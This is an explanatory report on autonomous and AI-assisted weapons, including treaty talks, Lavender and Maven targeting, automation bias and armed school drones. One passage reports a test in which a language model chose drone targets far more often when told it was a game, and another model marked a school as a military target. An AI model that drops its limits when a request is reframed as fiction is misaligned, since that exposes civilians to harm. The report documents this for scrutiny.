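In that mode the software treats any object as a target if it is approaching, its speed falls within set limits and it could hit the ship. The software doesn't identify whether the object is a missile.

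The table applies the draft's four limits to the gun and, for comparison, to a hypothetical drone that circles over a city, looks for military trucks and crashes into one.

| Limit | Ship's gun | Drone over a city |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Fast objects heading for the ship | Anything that looks like a military truck |
| Duration | As long as the crew leaves automatic mode on | Several hours |
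| Area | About 1.5 kilometres around the ship | A district the operator has marked on a map |
| Number of attacks | Until the crew stops it or ammunition runs out, after about 20 seconds of firing | One |

The drone can make fewer attacks than the gun but is much more dangerous to civilians, because of where it operates and how easily it could mistake a delivery lorry for a military truck. A treaty that capped only one of the four would not account for this.

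The gun largely meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, even though nobody approves each shot. The crew wants to stop missiles without hitting friendly aircraft, but the software responds only to movement, so the crew has to keep friendly aircraft away or switch the gun off. At sea this usually works. The captain is trained, understands the gun and is accountable for its use.

In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx, a gun built to stop missiles, shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's range. The incident shows that a weapon built for a narrow function can still hit the wrong target, but it left no responsibility gap, because the investigators traced the mistake to the officer's order.

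Under the chair's reading, the gun in automatic mode would probably count as an autonomous weapon, because it picks its targets from a category. The proposals would therefore regulate it but not ban it. The Pentagon's directive is more lenient toward such systems. Its 2023 version doesn't require senior officials to review supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks.

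### What is known about weapons in use

Armed forces have used defensive systems like Phalanx and Patriot for decades, and no one seriously disputes that these can select and attack targets automatically. The Harpy drone, which finds and attacks radars, is also well documented. The evidence is much weaker for weapons that seek out people or vehicles by themselves.

The most often cited case is from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that weapons including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating fighters there the year before. It said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that the Kargu-2 was operating autonomously during those attacks, or that it killed anyone while doing so, though many news reports called this the first time a robot had hunted people on its own. The manufacturer said an operator has to choose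 the target.

In Ukraine, both sides use drones that software can steer for the last part of the flight. A pilot picks a target on a screen, and the drone keeps steering towards it even if jamming cuts the radio link. A person has chosen that particular target, so these drones are closer to guided missiles than to Sparrow's aircraft. In 2023 a Ukrainian company, Saker, told *New Scientist* that its drones had also carried out attacks without a human operator, on a small scale. No independent evidence confirmed the claim.

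Before the November conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots issued a joint statement pointing to growing reports that armies are testing and deploying autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2026). These reports are hard to check. The same drone may fly with or without a pilot, and its wreckage rarely shows which mode it was in. Manufacturers want to advertise what their products can do, and armies prefer to keep it secret. Compliance with a treaty would be hard to check for the same reasons. The December draft contained no international inspections and relied on states to review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents.

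### What the experts agreed in September

The group of experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report sets out "elements of an instrument", meaning parts of a possible future document that may or may not be a treaty. They cover a definition of autonomous weapons, the application of the laws of war, human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability.

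Reaching consensus required cutting parts of the text, including a paragraph that restricted the manufacture and transfer of weapons that can't comply with the law, as the chair explained in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some states objected to "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. France later listed limits on a weapon changing its own mission among the missing elements. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

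The wording on human control also changed. The December draft had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the final text refers to "control and human judgment". In another United Nations transcript, a Greek delegate preferred the earlier phrase but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey said it understood the phrase to set no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control.

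These were some states' positions that month, according to the transcripts:

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria | Start negotiating a protocol, which would be a binding addition to the CCW |
| France | Could support negotiations, but would look for a mandate everyone accepts |
| China | Keep developing rules within the CCW under a mutually acceptable mandate |
| India | Keep deliberating, and don't stigmatise new technology |
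| United States | Work out in more detail how existing law applies, probably over several years |
| Turkey | The text should not lead to a binding treaty |
| Russia | No convincing case for new restrictions; each state should choose its own forms of control |

### The November conference

Pressure for negotiations grew before the review conference, which the CCW holds every five years. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine countries abstained. The vote overstates support for a treaty, since an instrument need not be binding. According to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a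 report from the news agency AFP published by Geo News, around 100 countries wanted binding rules.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a weaker agreement. States will "develop" an instrument over two years, because some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group of experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). AFP reports that the United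 States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because the states now have an agreed definition and a deadline, which they lacked a year ago, but the mandate does not restrict any weapons. Until they agree on restrictions, the existing laws of war and national policies such as Directive 3000.09 are the only limits on autonomous weapons.

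The CCW's consensus rule gives every member a veto, so Russia or the United States could block a binding protocol in 2028 as well. Løvold notes that the convention produced its last protocol in 2003. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions avoided the veto by writing treaties outside the CCW, in 1997 and 2008. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work on autonomous weapons in the same way. A separate treaty could start with the countries that already want one, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of the earlier two. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states joined the mine treaty but have since left it because they fear a Russian attack.

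## AI that recommends targets: Lavender and Maven

The definition of autonomous weapons from the Geneva talks excludes attacks on a target that a person has chosen, even if software suggested the target. Many armed forces say people stay in control when the machine recommends and a person decides. That depends on what the person does between seeing the recommendation and approving the strike. Most of the public evidence comes from Israel's war in Gaza and the American war with Iran.

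### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

On 7 October 2023 a Hamas-led attack killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel, and Israel began bombing Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relied on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in the war.

According to these officers, Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar characteristics, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests characteristics that a system like this could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group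 with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

At first, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One senior officer, whom the article calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just checking that it was a man. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, so that the air force could bomb it.

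The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings instead of people. Yuval Abraham of +972 reported in November 2023 that it was generating more potential targets than ever before. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the Israeli law lecturer Tal Mimran estimates that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is at least 50 times as fast.

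### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of these allegations. The IDF (2024) published an account of both tools, last updated in October 2026. The IDF also responded to the *Guardian*, which had reported the same allegations.

| Subject | What the officers said | What the IDF says |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | It scores people and marks them for attack | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence |
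| People marked | Up to 37,000 | It is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Errors | About 10% of the people marked | The tools reduce the risk of errors |
| Review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target is a man | An analyst examines the evidence, an intelligence officer approves the target and a commander decides whether to strike |
| Civilian deaths allowed | At times up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant | Commanders assess every strike individually |
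| The Gospel | It produces targets in large numbers | It suggests objects for an analyst to investigate |

Some of the IDF's statements could be true alongside the officers' accounts, because the IDF mainly describes its procedures and the officers describe what they did under time pressure. A rule that requires an independent examination doesn't show how long the examination took.

Other statements conflict directly. The IDF told the *Guardian* that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. But +972 obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the army had used it in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads, and stressed that people make the decisions. The lecture is better evidence about the software than anonymous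 testimony, but it can't show how carefully anyone checked the software's results in Gaza. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The officers' accounts are also not fully consistent. The officers said that permission to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, but one of them said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. If both statements are right, the unchecked lists may have led to fewer strikes than the article implies.

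### What the reported numbers would mean

As an illustration, suppose that the officers' figures are correct and apply to the whole list:

37,000 people × 10% = 3,700 people marked by mistake

37,000 people × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

At that pace, 20 officers could review the entire list in just over ten hours. At an hour per person, the review would take 37,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work for one analyst. An army that wants tens of thousands of targets within weeks therefore has to hire many analysts or accept very short reviews.

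The 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list and 37,000 was the list's size at its peak. The error rate is also uncertain. If the sample contained 400 people, for instance, a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 13% could easily produce a result of 10% by chance.

A bigger problem is that the threshold kept changing. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. Those people were presumably less likely to be militants, so the sample's error rate probably understates the rate for them. Checking that the target is a man also can't catch the mistake B. described as common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son or brother.

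### How Maven gets from a sensor to a strike

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which took over Project Maven after Google left. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every American regional command uses the system. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) describes a memo of 9 March in which the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, orders the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a permanent line in the budget. The maximum value of Palantir's contract had already risen from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion.

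The Pentagon has released only a general picture of how Maven works. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes an official's demonstration of the later steps, and Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, describes the map in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Together with Feinberg's memo, these accounts suggest roughly the following sequence:

1. Drones, satellites and other sensors send in images and data.
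2. Image-recognition software detects objects such as vehicles, labels them and follows them.
3. Maven shows them as dots on a map, with their coordinates and whether they are friendly or hostile.
4. An operator turns one of the dots into a proposed target. The software compares the aircraft and weapons available and offers the commander several ways to attack.
5. The commander approves a strike or rejects it.

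Language models were added to this process late. Newsmax reported in April that Claude let users query Maven in ordinary language. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* calls Claude the "brain" of Maven, which is misleading, since Maven was recognising objects years before Claude existed. A language model can still affect what a commander believes. If it summarises 20 intelligence reports and leaves out the one that casts doubt on a target, the commander may never learn of the doubt.

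A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the important question is whether Maven becomes a command-and-control platform. So far it has mostly helped people find targets, which then go to human review. The official thought the Pentagon might also start to run attacks from Maven, and called that "a big deal".

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using AI and said it "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". They struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Newsmax reports that the pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, or one every three to five minutes.

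It is much less certain how many of these targets came from Maven. NDTV says the system generated more than 1,000 strike options on the first day, but doesn't give a source for that number. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Newsmax how well Maven had performed.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whereas in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours every day, they had about five minutes for each target. Other people may have checked the targets afterwards, and Palantir sells the software, so the claim is weak evidence about how the military reviews targets, but it suggests what Palantir thinks its customers want.

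The worst known mistake happened on the first day, when an American air strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. The school stood next to a military compound, but a wall had separated them for years. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that unnamed sources blamed outdated intelligence and that former officials blamed people rather than AI. Bloomberg later reported that over-reliance on Maven also contributed, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. In late March, Democracy Now! said the Pentagon was investigating Maven's role.

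These explanations are compatible. Maven could have shown an old record exactly as someone had entered it, and an analyst could have trusted it because it appeared on a current map. In that case the software would have worked as designed and still contributed to the deaths.

### Why people approve what a computer suggests

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of mistake. People may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or follow a recommendation that other evidence shows is wrong.

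Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft while watching its gauges. Half had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers told these students that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. Students with the computer missed 41% of the problems it failed to report, while those without it missed only 3%. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

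The students had little training and nobody's life was at stake, so these rates can't simply be applied to an army. But professionals make similar mistakes. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, every airline pilot who received a false message about an engine fire shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after seeing advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little experience were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course for officers might therefore increase over-reliance.

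B.'s account of Lavender resembles the findings of these experiments. He said his team checked Lavender's results at first, but came to rely on it because it was usually right. He felt that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

Skitka and her colleagues found in a later experiment that people made fewer of these errors if they knew they would have to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. In Gaza, according to B., superiors shouted at officers to bring them more targets. An officer under that pressure has to answer for being slow, but a wrong name on a list of thousands may never be discovered. There is no formal responsibility gap, because the officer who approved the name is still responsible, but it may be unfair to put most of the blame on someone whose superiors allowed them 20 seconds to decide.

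### How a list of targets changes the decision

A recommendation can affect a decision even if a person checks it carefully. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid by American special forces on the home of the Islamic State's leader in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two other men in the vehicle were farm workers on their way home, and that the other two died. The US military rejected his claim.

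If the survivor is right, Maven's detection was still accurate, since there was a vehicle. Maven's narrow function was to find it, and the commander had to work out who was inside. But he faced that decision only because of the detection, and he had to make it quickly because he was in the middle of a raid.

Having large numbers of targets creates pressure to keep attacking. One of +972's sources said that when the pace of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank. Another said the targets never ended, because after each attack there were "another 36,000 waiting". A commander with thousands of possible targets is more likely than one with a dozen to ask which to attack next, rather than whether each is worth attacking.

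The way software presents options can also affect the decision. When Maven shows a commander three ways to attack a building, it may not include the option of waiting for better information. Lavender's score has a similar effect, because it reduces an uncertain judgement about a person's life to a number above or below a threshold. The officers who set that threshold decide about thousands of people at once, and whoever approves an individual strike may not know what it is.

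In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, sees the same problem across a whole war. He says these systems mainly produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused hitting more targets with winning. By O'Connor's count, the campaign hit 13,000 targets in its first month, but Iran was still fighting nearly nine months after the war began.

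### Whether the same tools could protect civilians

There is a good case for these tools. An analyst working by hand can also confuse two people with the same name or use an old map, and software can compare far more sources than a person. It could warn that a building is on the list of protected sites, that the latest photograph is five years old or that a family has moved back in. It could also speed up routine work, leaving analysts more time for difficult cases. B. himself said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

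The IDF says its tools make intelligence more precise, but it hasn't published error rates with and without them. The best available American figures come from Somalia, where the monitoring group Airwars counts deaths from alleged US strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Shabibi's comparison of the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after:

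| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike also rose by about a third. Maven may have had little to do with either increase, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before it arrived. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures therefore don't show that Maven caused more deaths, but they don't support the claim that it reduced them either. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because if a tool halved the civilian deaths per strike and the army carried out three times as many strikes, more civilians would die.

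General-purpose language models don't yet look like reliable checkers. Albeu reports that the research company Vals AI showed leading models recent satellite images of Minab and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of the tests, although one image showed children in a playground. In a separate test with drone footage, GPT-6 Astra selected targets 6% of the time, but 92% of the time when the researchers told it this was a computer game. Vals AI says its study doesn't measure accuracy in real combat, and a model asked to look for schools might do better than one asked to look for targets.

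An army could test whether its tools help by giving the same old intelligence files to two groups of analysts, only one of which had the software. It could then compare how many civilians each group wrongly marked as targets and how many real targets each missed. To learn what happens when the tools are used in war, investigators would also need to know which strikes used AI, how long each review took and who died.

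Analysts might approve 99% of the software's recommendations because it is excellent or because they have stopped checking, so the rejection rate alone doesn't show which is true. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine. An army can test whether they do by secretly adding false targets to the list and removing them before anyone can attack. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If analysts working at their normal pace approved most of the false targets, the army could no longer claim that human approval was an effective limit.

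## Police robots and school drones that can use force

Lavender and Maven recommend targets to people, whereas police have mostly used robots to carry out people's decisions at a distance. A company in Texas now offers schools drones that work the same way, for use against gunmen. The drones involve little AI, but they show what changes when the person using force is somewhere else.

### Dallas, San Francisco and Axon

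On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers at the end of a protest march in Dallas. Other officers cornered him in a college building and negotiated with him for hours. He said he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs. The police then attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a robot designed for bomb disposal, drove it towards him by remote control and set off the explosive, killing him. By most accounts, this was the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. David Brown, the police chief, said that any other option would have exposed his officers to grave danger.

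San Francisco debated whether police robots could use deadly force before any emergency arose. California law requires elected officials to approve police policies on military equipment, and in November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to allow it, but only when lives were in imminent danger and other kinds of force were inadequate. The police said they didn't plan to give robots guns but might send one in with explosives. After a public outcry, the board reversed its decision a week later.

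Earlier that year Axon, which makes Tasers, had announced plans to develop Taser drones to stop school shooters. The announcement came nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A few weeks before the announcement, Axon's ethics board, which could advise the company but not overrule it, had voted 8–4 against even a small trial with police. Within days of the announcement, nine of the board's 12 members resigned and Axon paused the project. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026), the board worried that the drones would stun innocent pupils or that hackers would abuse them.

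### From the panic button to the pilots

Mithril Defense, an Austin company that trades as Campus Guardian Angel, has since put a similar idea into practice, using pepper gel instead of Tasers. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, had seen small drones work against soldiers in Ukraine and thought a non-lethal version might have saved lives in Uvalde. Florida's legislature paid $557,000 for a trial at three high schools, and Deltona High School, near Orlando, was the first to install the drones. LaGrone reports that the company didn't try to cover the whole school, which has 13 boxes of three drones each in places such as the cafeteria and gym.

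Florida has since approved another $564,500, according to News4JAX's *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops $1M* (2026). Georgia is paying for a trial at five schools, and a charter school in Colorado is buying its own system.

Straight Arrow News' *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* and Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) describe how the system would work in an attack:

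1. A teacher presses a panic button or uses an app, which alerts a control room in Austin, more than 1,000 miles from Deltona.
2. One member of the team there looks for the attacker and another picks the best views from the school's cameras. Others talk to teachers and police, and a tactical commander directs the response.
3. Pilots fly the drones out of their boxes, using the drones' cameras and a three-dimensional map of the school.
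4. If someone is carrying a gun but not shooting, the team can speak through the drone and try to persuade them to put it down.
5. If the person is shooting, the pilots go straight to ramming them or spraying them with pepper gel.

The drones also have sirens and flashing lights, and send live video to the police. The company aims to respond within five seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate them within 60. Marston says most of the killing in school shootings happens in the first 120 seconds.

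Human pilots fly every drone. Bill King, the company's other founder, told Geo News that people often ask whether AI operates the drones and are reassured when he says no. The company's plans might put pressure on it to automate some of the flying. It hopes to serve thousands of schools, and each alert needs several pilots within seconds, so simultaneous false alarms at several schools could occupy many of its staff. Software that flew the drones to the right corridor would reduce the pilots' work. Gwern expects this kind of pressure to turn tools into agents.

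### What the trials can measure

The drones have never faced a real attacker. Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, notes that they can break some windows but can't get through closed doors. In a standard lockdown, teachers are supposed to close and lock their doors, which can keep the drones out too. If an attacker goes into a classroom and shuts the door, the company plans to guard the area outside, which would protect the rest of the school but not the children in the room.

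A few trial schools are very unlikely to show whether the drones save lives. A *Washington Post* count cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer records 435 school shootings since 1999, or about 16 a year. The United States has roughly 100,000 public schools. If every school had the same risk, then

100,000 schools ÷ 16 shootings a year ≈ 6,000 years between shootings at any one school.

Florida's three schools together would have one about every 2,000 years. The risk at high schools is probably above average, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

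The Florida Senate's *Local Funding Initiative Request* (2025), which names Marston as the person requesting the money and his company as the recipient, proposes to measure violent incidents, response times and whether people feel safer. Drills can measure response times, but a fall in violent incidents at three schools could have many causes. The budget also includes $36,000 for "market research and business development teams" to assess how well the trial works, and those teams would have an interest in a good result. Marston says the company is working with the University of Florida on an independent study of how much faster drones reach a shooter than officers do. That would be more useful, but it wouldn't show whether the drones can stop the shooter.

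### Who decides to use force

Accounts of who can authorise force have changed. In 2025 Facilities Dive reported that a company commander decides on engagement. That November, The Washington Times (2025) wrote that only a sworn school district officer could authorise force. By April 2026, according to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026), the pilots reserved the right to act independently during an attack, though Marston said the company deferred to the police in most cases. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) describes a policy of asking the police for permission but not waiting for it in an emergency.

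There is a good reason not to make a drone wait for permission to use force. In Uvalde, police took 77 minutes to confront and kill the gunman, and a drone that waited for approval during that time would have achieved little. But mistakes are also most likely in the opening seconds, when several teachers may be pressing their buttons at once, pupils are running, and the first officers may arrive in ordinary clothes with guns in their hands. The need for permission therefore gives the least protection when people most need it. Some of the Georgia schools also have no police officer on campus, so the company would have to get permission from someone who is not yet at the scene.

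The drones' purpose is a little wider than the name "active shooter" suggests. The Florida funding request describes a programme to stop school shooters, but Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones could also intervene if a pupil pulled a knife, though they wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight. Many people would accept that extension, since a knife can kill. However, the drones could just as easily spray two unarmed boys, and only a policy that the company can change prevents this.

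Two Texas school districts considered a firmer limit. They were interested in drones as flying cameras but apparently not in the weapons (Magill, 2025). A drone without pepper gel can still show police where the attacker is, but it could also still ram someone.

### Whether the drones are legal weapons

Florida Statutes' *Prohibited possession, alteration, or operation of unmanned aircraft or unmanned aircraft system* (2025) makes it illegal to fly a drone with an attached weapon. The state's definition of a weapon includes chemical devices but exempts small self-defence sprays that people carry with them, and it isn't clear whether pepper gel mounted on a drone fits either group. Florida's education department is paying for the drones, so it presumably considers them lawful, but no court seems to have ruled on the question. The ban applies even when a person is flying the drone, because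 the law's definition of a drone covers both piloted and autonomous aircraft, whether their payload is lethal or not, according to an analysis by the Florida Legislature.

Federal law forbids arming a drone with anything readily capable of causing death or serious injury. In an interview for *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools* (Magill, 2025), Marston argued that his equipment falls outside this ban and that federal aviation rules don't apply indoors anyway.

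His first argument is easier to accept for pepper gel than for ramming. Geo News gives the drone's weight as about two pounds, or 0.9 kilograms. At 60 miles per hour, which is 26.8 metres per second, its kinetic energy is

½ × 0.9 × 26.8² ≈ 320 joules.

A baseball thrown at 90 miles per hour has about 120 joules of kinetic energy. The Washington Times reports that the drones weigh four to six pounds, and a six-pound drone would have three times the energy of a two-pound one at the same speed. Energy alone doesn't determine how bad an injury will be, because a plastic frame may break and spread the impact, but a direct hit on a child's head could clearly be dangerous.

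### Who would answer for an injury

Suppose a pilot in Austin flies a drone into a pupil who is running away from the gunman. Because a person was flying the drone, there is no responsibility gap of the kind Sparrow describes. But several people each made part of the decision, and each could blame another.

| Who | Why they might be liable | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot | Flew the drone into the wrong person | Followed the commander's order and reasonably believed the pupil was the attacker |
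| The company | Employed the pilot, built the drone and wrote the policy | Acted on a false or confused report from the school |
| The school district | Had the drones installed; its staff raised the alarm | Relied on a state programme and had no control over the flight |
| The sheriff | A deputy approved the force | Nobody asked the deputy, or the deputy was given wrong information |

The public documents don't settle the matter. Marston told Magill in April 2025 that the company was still working out who would take responsibility for using force, partly because of the licensing rules for private guards. In the Florida funding request, the answer to a question about penalties if the company fails to deliver is only "financial penalties". Campus Guardian Angel's *Master Security Services Agreement* (2025), a draft for the school district in Boerne, Texas, lists only the company and the district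 as parties and gives the company's Texas licence number as "Pending". Boerne had no contract to install the system, according to The Texas Tribune's *Photos*, so the draft shows only what the company proposed.

The pupil's family would probably get some money. Employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work, and The Washington Times reported that the company had insurance of up to $5 million for each bystander injured by a pepper round or flash grenade, though it didn't mention ramming. In *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?*, Yona considers a claim against the school, where the family would have to show that the district's negligence caused the injury. Florida also caps the damages people can win from public bodies. Yona adds that someone wounded in a school without drones might sue it for not having them.

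A family might also claim that using the drone violated the pupil's constitutional rights. Qualified immunity protects individual police officers from such claims unless they broke clearly established law. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court refused this protection to guards at a privately run prison. If courts treated the pilots the same way, the pilots would be easier to sue than a deputy who made the same mistake.

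Compensation alone wouldn't hold the pilot accountable. A Florida state commission can revoke a deputy's certification, but it has no such power over a drone racer in Texas. The contract could partly make up for this by requiring the company, after any use of force, to identify the pilot and commander, hand over all recordings and submit to an outside investigation. Florida could make those terms a condition of its funding.

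### What an officer on the scene can do

If a teacher sees a boy with a pistol in a corridor and presses the button, the school's police officer may recognise him as a member of the drama club and the pistol as a prop. She can walk up to him and ask for it. A drone pilot who has never been to the school would see on a screen a boy with a gun. The pilot can also hold back and talk to him, but first has to suspect that he may not be an attacker.

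Knowing the pupils also helps in real attacks. Some children freeze when they hear a siren and others won't obey a voice from a machine, and someone who works at the school may know which children these are. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he feared the drones would hit a fleeing pupil, or that a pilot would mistake a police officer for the gunman. The company's liaisons are supposed to prevent such mistakes by talking to people at the school, but a teacher hiding under a desk may not be able to tell them much.

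The officer can also refuse an order, and so can the pilot of a remotely flown drone. In Dallas, the person who built the bomb and the person who drove the robot could each have refused. An autonomous drone differs in an important way, because it would carry out any order except in the circumstances its programmers had chosen.

| | Officer at the school | Pilot in Austin | Autonomous drone (hypothetical) |
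|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Can respond to anything they notice | Can respond to what the cameras and liaisons show | Limited to what it was built or trained to handle |
| Refusing an order | Possible | Possible | Only where programmed |
| Local knowledge | Often good | Maps, cameras and phone calls | Maps and stored data |
| Fear for their own life | Yes | No | No |
| Records | Body camera, if worn and switched on | Video from every drone | Video and logs |
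| Who can be questioned and disciplined | The officer, by superiors and the state | The pilot, mainly by the company | Only the people behind it |

The drones at Deltona don't replace anyone. The school has a full-time deputy, Trevor Autrey, who told LaGrone that the drones would help him find an attacker and serve as a distraction. The losses in the table would matter more if schools began to use drones in place of officers. A 2025 Texas bill would have let schools use drones instead of the armed guards that state law requires. Schools also have a financial reason to replace officers. Marguerite Roza, an education finance professor, estimated for The Washington Times that the drones cost about $20 per pupil each year, compared with $220 for a full-time security officer.

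### Force when no officer is in danger

American police may use deadly force against someone who poses a serious threat to the officer or to other people, a rule the Supreme Court set out in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). Officers who shoot someone often say that they feared for their own lives. An officer in a control room can't give that reason when only a robot is facing the suspect.

*"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"* (2016), by the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro, argues that a police robot can't justify killing in self-defence because it has no life to defend. An attack on it only damages property, and the police may not kill someone to protect property. Force could still be justified to defend other people, but the robot or its operator would have to judge whether the suspect is about to hurt someone and whether anything milder would prevent it. Asaro thought this far too difficult to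 automate, since even a gesture of surrender can be ambiguous. He called for a moratorium on designing robots that use violent force against people.

Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, is more open to police robots. In *Policing Police Robots* (2016), she says they could keep officers out of danger and might make arrests safer for suspects. But she argues that lawmakers need to decide in advance when a robot may use force, because existing rules are written for an officer who is present and vulnerable.

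A drone pilot can justify using force against an active school shooter as defence of others, because pupils are in danger whether or not an officer is. The Dallas case is harder. Johnson had murdered five people and was threatening to kill more, but he was cornered. The police could say that he would have shot anyone who tried to arrest him. That danger justifies killing him only if they had to go in at that point. Whether they did depends on how seriously they took his claim about the bombs and how long they could safely have kept him there.

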